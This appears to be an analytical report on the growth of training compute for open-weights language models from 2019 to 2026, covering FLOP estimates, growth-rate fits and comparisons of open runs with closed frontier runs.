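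| Grok-2 | xAI | Aug 2025 | 115B / 270B | – | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and time | Medium | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Dec 2025 | 37B / 671B | V3's, plus further training | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6ND plus estimate | Medium | Capability |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Dec 2025 | 32B / 355B | 23T | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | Medium | Neither |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Jan 2026 | 32B / 1T | 30.5T | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Capability |
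| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Feb 2026 | 40B / 744B | 28.5T | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Neither |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Apr 2026 | as GLM-5 | – | 6.8 × 10²⁴ or more | From GLM-5 | Low | Capability |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Apr 2026 | as K2.5 | – | 5.8 × 10²⁴ or more | From K2.5 | Low | Capability |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 49B / 1.6T | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | High | Disputed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Jul 2026 | 104B / 2.8T | 15.5T to 40T assumed | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6ND, tokens assumed | Low | Capability |

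### Public research efforts, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. It did not publish the number of training tokens, so the training compute can be estimated only to an order of magnitude, at 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-2 drew attention for its unusually fluent text, but T5-11B, which Google had published two weeks earlier, was a larger open run. Google trained it on about a trillion tokens. T5 has one network that processes the input and another that generates the output, and each token passes through only one of them. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, half of what it would have been if every token had passed through all 11 billion parameters.

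OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3's training run used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly ten times as much as T5's. The first open model to narrow the gap with GPT-3 was GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released in February 2022. Its training run used less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and announced it in May 2022. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest one, so OPT-175B was not an open-weights model in the usual sense. BLOOM, released in July, was the first open-weights model trained with more compute than GPT-3. BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers that Hugging Face coordinated, trained it on a French public supercomputer.

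### Meta's lead, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA-65B to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone posted the weights publicly, so anyone could get them regardless of the licence. LLaMA-65B has about a third as many parameters as BLOOM, but Meta trained it on nearly four times as many tokens, so the run used about 40% more compute.

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and let most companies use it freely. The 6ND estimate of its training compute is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly higher than the estimate from chip-hours. Two months later, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B, which took 4.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B.

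Falcon-180B may have held the record until April 2024, but xAI's Grok-1, released in March, could have led for a few weeks. Grok-1 has 79 billion active parameters by Tramel's count, so about 8 trillion training tokens would have been enough to match Falcon-180B. xAI did not disclose the number of tokens, but 8 trillion is plausible because the US company Databricks trained DBRX, also released in March, on 12 trillion, according to Tramel. DBRX has 36 billion active parameters, so its training took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Falcon-180B's.

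Any such lead ended in April, when Meta released Llama 3 70B. Estimates for that run range from 6.3 to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reached 1.8 × 10²⁵ in June, and Llama 3.1 405B more than doubled that in July. The record for open-weights training compute had risen 45-fold in the year since Llama 2.

Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, came out a day after Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure low-precision because it combines details of Mistral's earlier model and training cluster with benchmark scores. To hold the record, Mistral Large 2 would need to have used almost twice the estimated compute.

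### Sparse models take the capability lead

Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable open-weights model for only about two months. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B narrowly surpassed it with a fifth of the training compute, and DeepSeek-V3 took the lead from Qwen2.5-72B in December.

Qwen2.5-72B is dense, and its 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP remained the highest total for any Chinese flagship in Tramel's list, which runs to February 2026. Over the same period, these flagships grew from 72 billion total parameters to a trillion as developers switched to mixtures of experts. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot reports that the model has a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used with two thirds as many total parameters.

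Alibaba's Qwen3-32B may have taken more compute to train than the flagship of its family, Qwen3-235B, despite being a much smaller model. According to the description that Tramel quotes, Alibaba trained all the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, which puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-32B is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token, and the same calculation gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison assumes that the token count applies to both models.

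The best open models improved during 2025 with little change in compute. Epoch AI gives the May update of DeepSeek-R1 an ECI of 142, compared with 140 for the January version. Qwen3-235B reached 145.8 in July, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December. The error ranges of the last two overlap almost completely, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same, at 145.6, so any of the three could have been the strongest open model at the end of the year. Which one was strongest makes little difference to the compute series, because all three took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

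Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's first open-weights language model since GPT-2, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and rates the entry "Confident". This figure is harder to explain because the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters. Pre-training would have needed 160 trillion tokens to use that much compute, four times the highest count in Tramel's list. OpenAI disclosed that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. To reach Epoch's figure in that time, each chip would have to average about 650 trillion FLOP per second, two thirds of its 16-bit peak, so the estimate probably assumes 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still enough to pre-train on almost 100 trillion tokens. Either reinforcement learning took much of the compute or the chips ran well below 40% of the 16-bit peak. With an ECI of 141, gpt-oss-120b led neither series.

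Meta's open models also used less training compute after Llama 3.1. Tramel reports that Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Maverick on 22 trillion, which accounts for the difference in their compute. Meta has not published the weights of the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, whose preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been a record for an open-weights model.

Some government-backed projects now train models at roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, built for the South Korean government's programme to develop domestic AI models. Its developers planned around a fixed budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. With a 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, that budget allows 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train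 the model on about 14 trillion tokens. Using 8-bit arithmetic could raise the total compute by up to a factor of two.

### The trillion-parameter models of 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes mixing images with text early in this training, whereas earlier developers had often added images near the end. The extra tokens roughly doubled the model's training compute, to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its ECI of 148.2 was the highest of any open model in January 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5, released two weeks later, used more compute but scored 146.6.

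Both developers released stronger versions in April. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for either. They appear to build on GLM-5 and K2.5, so the compute totals for those earlier models are reasonable minimums for the new ones.

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the same month. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens:

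6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is nearly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The smaller V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither figure includes post-training.

DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro is the best open model, but rates it only level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work in many steps. V4-Pro's place in the strongest-model series therefore depends on the choice of tests.

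Kimi K3 had a much clearer lead over other open models when its weights came out in late July. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cites a score of 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 51.1 for GLM-5.2, the next best open model. The best closed model scored 59.9.

Moonshot also deliberately increased K3's scale, giving it 104 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's argument in the technical report that open developers had spent two years improving post-training and the use of compute after deployment while most models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot predicts there that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless pre-training grows as well. The compute figures support the first part of this argument even better than the parameter counts do, since Llama 3.1 405B's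 training-compute record had already stood for two years.

The strongest-model series may not keep rising, however. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) finds that DeepSeek's newer, smaller model performs about as well as V4-Pro before post-training. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, and DeepSeek lists its active count as "8B/16B". If it trained on 33 trillion tokens, like V4-Pro, the run took at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek credits better training data for part of the gain. A model of this kind could replace K3 as the strongest and lower the series again, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024.

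### Could any newer model be larger than Llama 3.1 405B?

Among the recent models, K3 has the best chance of having matched Llama 3.1 405B in training compute. Its active parameter count is well established, since Tim Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent reimplementation of the design, arrives at 104.1 billion. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, doesn't give a token count, so any estimate has to assume one. With the 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2, K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as V4-Pro. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would bring it to 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Moonshot would have needed about 61 trillion tokens to equal Llama 3.1 405B.

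Training on long texts could add to these totals. K3 can process about a million tokens at once, and 24 of its 93 layers compare each token with all earlier ones. By the attention formula for ordinary models, training on a trillion tokens in sequences of that length would add about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not enough to change the ranking.

Reinforcement learning could add more compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model attempts tasks, for training and evaluation. If pre-training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, K3 would need another 1.7 × 10²⁵ from post-training to match Llama. At 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, this is about 17 trillion tokens of attempts, or more than 320,000 per sandbox. A long programming task can use that many tokens, but such a high average seems unlikely. K3 probably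 remains below the record, but confirming this would require its full token counts.

Other recent open models have far fewer active parameters. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) gives sizes for several mid-sized ones, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a new family, unrelated to Moonshot's K2, whose largest model has 379 billion parameters in total. To match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, each of these models would need far more tokens than any developer has reported.

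| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104B | 61 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 130 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 24B | 270 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18B | 350 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 16B | 390 trillion or more |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 12B | 530 trillion |

The same problem applies to Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 and listed Ultra at up to 50 billion active parameters. It trained the small Nano version on 25 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for Ultra, the training run would take about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total.

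The same arithmetic offers a quick check on whether newer flagships such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro set a new record for training compute. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 158 billion active parameters to do so, 1.5 times as many as K3.

### Which xAI weights are public

xAI has published the weights of two flagship models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2 in August 2025. Grok-2 comes closest to Llama 3.1 405B among the later releases. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the training time, the hardware available to xAI, and statements from the company and Elon Musk. Llama's figure is only 27% higher, so a modest error in the Grok-2 estimate could reverse the order.

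The downloaded weights suggest that the estimate for Grok-2, if wrong, is more likely to be too high. The model's configuration file implies about 270 billion parameters, of which 115 billion are active. At that size, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 43 trillion training tokens. The highest count that Tramel lists for an open model from 2024 is 18 trillion, which would put Grok-2 at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI may have used far more text than its competitors, but it would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to exceed Llama's training compute.

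Grok-3's weights do not appear to be public, although Musk promised to release them. By Epoch AI's estimates, releasing them would raise the training compute record for open-weights models nine- to twelvefold, about the same increase as from Falcon-180B to Llama 3.1 405B.

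## How fast open training compute has grown

The training-compute record for open-weights models rose tenfold in the eleven months to July 2024 and has probably not changed since. The compute used to train the strongest open model fell sharply in late 2024. Since then it has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.6 a year, depending on how much text Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

### From dated estimates to a growth rate

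Training budgets tend to grow by multiplication, so analysts express growth as a factor per year. For two models with training compute C₁ and C₂, released t years apart, the factor is

g = (C₂ / C₁)^(1/t)

Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, used ten times the training compute of Falcon-180B, released 0.88 years earlier on 6 September 2023. Between the two releases, compute grew about 14-fold a year (10^(1/0.88)), doubling every 3.2 months (12 × log 2 / log 14).

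With more than two models, the usual method is to plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fit a straight line. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale because multiplying by the same factor always adds the same distance. If the line rises by b powers of ten a year, compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year.

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included in the fit. A line fitted only to models that set compute records always slopes upward, because each record is higher than the last by definition. It also can't show a plateau, because a period without new records adds no points.

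Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* instead uses a running top ten, meaning every model that was among the ten largest at its release. Epoch AI found that the growth rate for AI as a whole stayed fairly stable when it varied the cutoff from the top 1 to the top 20. To measure uncertainty, it drew 1,000 random samples from its list of models, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line to each. This technique, called bootstrapping, works poorly for a series of five or ten models because many samples consist largely of the same few models repeated.

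### A surge and then a plateau

Ten models each set a new training compute record for open models between October 2019 and July 2024, counting Google's UL2 (May 2022), which Epoch AI lists at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A line fitted to all ten gives growth of 4.6 times a year (90% interval: 2.9 to 7.3). Without the earliest, T5-11B, the estimate rises to 10 times a year (6.8 to 15.5).

T5-11B has this much influence because it came out more than two years before the next record-setting model. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because the standard formula for them assumes that the models scatter independently around the line, which successive records can't do.

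Llama 3.1 405B has held the training compute record among open-weights models for more than 26 months. Even a very high token count for Kimi K3 would barely change the growth rate. With 80 trillion tokens, K3 would have used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30% more than Llama 3.1 405B used two years earlier.

Meanwhile, the largest open model grew from 405 billion total parameters to 2.8 trillion in two years, a factor of 2.6 per year. Moonshot AI says its Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch.

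The five largest open runs at each date show the trend more fully than the largest run alone. The averages below are geometric means, so a doubling counts the same at any scale, and each release is counted once.

| Date | Five largest open runs | Average FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B, LLaMA-65B, BLOOM, GLM-130B, Falcon-40B | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon-180B | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
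| October 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large 2, Nemotron-4 340B, Kimi K3 | 2.1 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

The average rose 29-fold in the first year, so the increase extended well beyond one company's flagship model. After that, the average grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Three of the five largest open training runs as of October 2026 date from the summer of 2024.

Removing Llama 3.1 405B from the record changes the speed of the surge much more than the plateau. Mistral Large 2, released a day later, would have taken the record with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth since Falcon-180B would have been a factor of 7 a year instead of 14. Grok-2 would have raised the record to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its weights came out in August 2025. That is a factor of only 1.4 in 13 months, so growth would still have slowed abruptly after July 2024.

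Epoch AI had a similar problem with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to simulate games. Without them, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 per year after 2018. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3 because they raise the starting point for later growth.

### Growth in the strongest-model series

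Calculating a growth rate for the strongest-model series requires using the same method to estimate compute for the first and last models. By the 6ND method, pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 2.95 in 16 months, or about 2.25 a year, with a doubling time of 10 months. Operations that 6ND omits don't affect this ratio if they make up the same proportion of both runs.

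Comparing compute figures calculated by different methods can produce very different growth rates. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, includes DeepSeek's further training on top of V3, while the V4-Pro figure covers only pre-training. Comparing these two totals, less than five months apart, would suggest growth of about eight times a year.

The growth rate also depends on which model is the endpoint. Growth since DeepSeek-V3 falls to 1.5 times a year if the endpoint is Kimi K2.6, V4-Pro's main rival in April 2026. This figure uses Kimi K2.5's pre-training total as K2.6's compute.

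The growth rate from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 depends on K3's undisclosed token count. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, training compute grew by a factor of 2.0 a year. With 40 trillion tokens, the top of the plausible range, the factor was 3.6.

A fit to more of the leading models shows how strongly the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B. The fits below estimate pre-training compute as 6ND, count each pre-trained base once, and assume that K3 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same figure used for V4-Pro.

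| Models in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5, V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | 1.0 times (flat) |
| The same without Llama 3.1 405B | 1.8 times |
| The same from DeepSeek-V3 onward | 2.8 times |

The last fit has only five points and a 90% interval of 1.5 to 5.1. Its central estimate ranges from 2.0 to 3.0 depending on the number of tokens assumed for K3. These figures support the conclusion that training compute has grown since DeepSeek-V3, but they are too uncertain to give a precise rate.

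It is also too early to look for a change of pace within the strongest-model series, which has seven distinct bases since July 2024. When Epoch AI tested for breaks in its trends, it required at least ten models on each side.

### More tokens, fewer active parameters

Because 6ND is a product, any change in compute splits exactly into a change in active parameters and a change in tokens.

| Change | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute |
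|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B to Llama 3.1 405B | × 2.3 | × 4.5 | × 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V3 | ÷ 10.9 | ÷ 1.05 | ÷ 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | × 1.3 | × 2.2 | × 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B to V4-Pro | ÷ 8.3 | × 2.1 | ÷ 3.9 |

The fall in training compute in late 2024 came almost entirely from the switch to a mixture of experts, since DeepSeek used nearly as many tokens as Meta. Compute later recovered mostly because developers trained on more tokens, which account for about three quarters of the increase from DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro on a logarithmic scale.

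K3 seems to have grown differently. It has 2.1 times as many active parameters as V4-Pro, and Moonshot would have needed to train it on 70 trillion tokens to match V4-Pro's number of training tokens per active parameter.

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weights models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Its sample runs to July 2025 and ranges from BLOOM, with about 2 tokens per parameter, to Qwen2.5-32B, with 554. Falcon-180B had 19, Llama 3.1 405B had 39 and DeepSeek-V3 had 400.

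The sample mixes large and small models, which affects the trend. Meta trained both Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so the smaller model has 286 tokens per parameter and the larger one has 29. A few of the ratios are also weak evidence of how much training data was used. For Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI had no published token count and appears to have calculated one from its own compute estimate.

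Training a model with N active parameters on r tokens per active parameter takes D = rN tokens and C = 6rN² of compute. If r follows the trend and grows 3.1 times a year, N can increase only if compute grows faster than that, and it has to shrink if compute grows more slowly. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, r rose from 400 to 673, or only about 1.5 times a year, which left room for a modest increase in active parameters.

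### Why developers exceed the Chinchilla ratio

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that, for a model to predict text as accurately as possible with a given amount of training compute, its parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. The Chinchilla model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the standard rule of thumb.

At that ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. The optimal number of parameters therefore rises with the square root of compute. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been enough to train a dense model with 284 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek instead trained a model with 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens.

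The Chinchilla calculation minimises only training compute. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves compute each time someone uses it. The 284-billion-parameter alternative would need 5.8 times as much compute per token as V4-Pro. After about 21 trillion tokens of use, the extra compute would equal the amount used to pre-train V4-Pro.

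Reinforcement learning adds to the advantage of a small model, because the model has to generate large amounts of text during training. But a heavily trained model learns less from each extra token, so the developer either accepts a somewhat weaker model for the training compute used or trains for longer to make up the difference.

It isn't clear how far Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to mixtures of experts, because experts that a given token doesn't use still add capacity to store what the model learns. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 training tokens per total parameter, Kimi K2 has 16 and V4-Pro has 21, all close to Chinchilla's ratio. Much of these models' apparent excess over that ratio therefore comes from their sparse design.

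Dense models provide cleaner evidence that developers train past the Chinchilla ratio. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-72B on 248, both more than ten times that ratio.

*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, written before the active parameter count was known, judged K3 very likely overtrained by this standard. The actual count supports that judgement when the ratio is calculated with active parameters. Even with only the 15.5 trillion training tokens used for Kimi K2, K3 would have 149 tokens per active parameter. The essay leaves open how much of the benefit of extra training is lost by departing from the optimal ratio.

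### Comparison with the frontier trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is roughly 10,000-fold. The trend is based on the five largest models at each date, open or closed.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
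| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Largest open run, fit to records | Oct 2019 to Jul 2024 | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
| Largest open run | Jul 2024 to Oct 2026 | Probably none | – |
| Five largest open runs | Jul 2024 to Oct 2026 | About 1.3 times | 2 to 3 years |
| Strongest open model, DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | Dec 2024 to Apr 2026 | 2.25 times | 10 months |
| Strongest open model, DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 | Dec 2024 to Jul 2026 | 2.0 to 3.6 times | 6.5 to 12 months |

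The first two rows are similar partly because of the dates they happen to use, since the open record grew unevenly. If it had grown fivefold every year from BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in July 2022, it would have reached about 10²⁵ in July 2024 and 2.4 × 10²⁶ in July 2026. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times the 2024 figure when it came out. Two years later the record had not changed, and it was about a sixth of the 2026 figure.

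Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, nearly twice as fast as for the largest AI systems. It attributes the difference to language models starting out much smaller and catching up around 2020. After that, compute for the largest language models continued to grow about fivefold a year. Open models also grew quickly from a low base between 2022 and 2024, but compute for their largest training runs then stopped growing.

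Individual developers don't all follow the pattern of the open record. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each grown about 5x a year up to May 2024, and for Meta's about 7x. DeepSeek's growth from V3 to V4-Pro was less than half as fast as OpenAI's. Moonshot could have matched the 5x rate between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later if it trained K3 on about 25 trillion tokens, fewer than the 30.5 trillion used for Kimi K2.5.

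## How far open training runs trail closed ones in compute

By the latest public estimates, the largest closed training run used about 13 times as much compute as the largest open-weights run. In July 2024 the two were nearly equal. The estimates for closed models stop in 2025, so the current gap could be much larger.

The gap can be measured as a ratio or as a lag. The compute ratio is the training compute of a closed model divided by that of an open model at the same date, so a ratio below 1 means the open model used more. The compute lag is the time between the first closed run to use a given amount of compute and the first open-weights release trained with at least that much. Until such a release appears, the lag is at least the time since the closed run.

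If closed and open training compute both grow by a factor of g a year and open runs trail by L years, the ratio of closed to open compute is gᴸ. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, a 16-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 8.5. A ratio of that size can therefore persist for years without open developers falling further behind in time.

### The ratio between the largest runs

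The table compares the largest closed run released by each date with the largest open one. The closed figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except the one for Google's PaLM, which is calculated with 6ND. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Date | Largest closed run | Largest open run | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | BLOOM, 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.5 |
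| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | LLaMA-65B, 5.5 × 10²³ | 38 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| July 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3, 3.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 to 12 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

Meta's surge in 2023 and 2024 explains only part of the fall to 1.3. The closed record also did not rise for 14 months after Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes 2024 as a year when models of GPT-4's scale proliferated. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all lie between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. More companies could afford a run of that size, but none of them is known to have used much more compute.

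Larger clusters ended the pause. A commenter in the 2024 forum discussion *Things that confuse me about the current AI market* calculated that 100,000 H100s would do 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at 30% utilization. That is twice the compute of the Llama 3.1 405B run, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. The commenter expected xAI to have such a cluster by the end of 2024, and xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The closed record rose at least sevenfold while the open record did not change, so the ratio returned to roughly its December 2023 level.

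### The lag at each size

| Amount of compute | First closed model | First open model at least as large | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, April 2022 | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 17 months |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | None by October 2026 | At least 34 months |
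| 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, February 2025 | None by October 2026 | At least 20 months |

The estimated lag at GPT-4's level of compute is fairly reliable. Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times the compute estimated for GPT-4, so it passed GPT-4 unless that estimate is far too low. Mistral Large 2, released a day after Llama, has the same estimated compute as GPT-4, so the lag would hardly change without Llama.

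A modest error in the compute estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra would greatly change the measured lag. If Google used a quarter less compute than Epoch AI estimates, Llama 3.1 405B matched Gemini after seven and a half months. Epoch AI based its estimate on test scores and known hardware details, and labels it low-precision. The forum commenter put Gemini at 10²⁶ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate, which would have made the July 2024 ratio 2.6 instead of 1.3.

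Grok 3 is a better guide to how the lag has changed, because both of Epoch AI's figures for its training compute are at least nine times the record for open models. Open developers took 16 months to pass GPT-4's compute, and by October 2026 they had already gone longer than that without passing Grok 3's.

Llama 4 Behemoth could have kept the lag steady, but Meta did not publish its weights. Meta announced the model in April 2025, 16 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its compute is slightly above Gemini's.

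### Recent open models against GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4

The strongest open models have used much less compute than the largest open model, so closed models exceed them by a higher ratio. The table shows how many times as much compute each closed model used.

| Open model | FLOP | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 6.8 | 52 |
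| Kimi K3 | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.6 to 6.8 | 20 to 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 | 1.7 | 13 |

DeepSeek released V4-Pro 37 months after GPT-4 and pre-trained it with less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute. K3, released more than three years after GPT-4, may have been the first leading open model since Llama to match GPT-4's pre-training compute. K3's compute would equal the GPT-4 estimate if it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro.

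These ratios probably overstate the gap somewhat. The figures for V4-Pro and K3 cover only pre-training, while estimates based on a closed developer's hardware and training time may also include post-training. If post-training added 50% to V4-Pro's total, the ratio to GPT-5 would fall from 6.8 to 4.5, and the ratio to Grok 4 from 52 to 34.

Two other candidates for the largest open run appeared in 2026. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which compares models on a cybersecurity benchmark, counts Qwen3.8-2.4T and Mistral Large 4 as open-weight. Neither seems to have a public compute estimate, but a rough one is possible for the Qwen model if "2.4T" means 2.4 trillion total parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. With the same proportion, Qwen3.8-2.4T would have 103 billion active parameters, almost as many as K3. Training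 it on the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well below the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, though a less sparse design or more training text could make up the difference. Even if an open run reached 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Grok 4 would still have used 10 times as much compute, down from 13 times.

### Epoch AI's findings on compute

The best-known result of Epoch AI's November 2024 report on open models is how far they lag behind closed models in test performance. TIME reported the lag as about one year, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the report for a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Neither figure measures how long open developers took to match the size of closed training runs.

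Epoch AI's researchers also examined training compute and found, according to TIME, that open models can sometimes perform as well as closed ones with less compute because of more efficient algorithms. Compute is therefore a less reliable proxy for capability when one side's methods improve faster or when the compared models come from different years.
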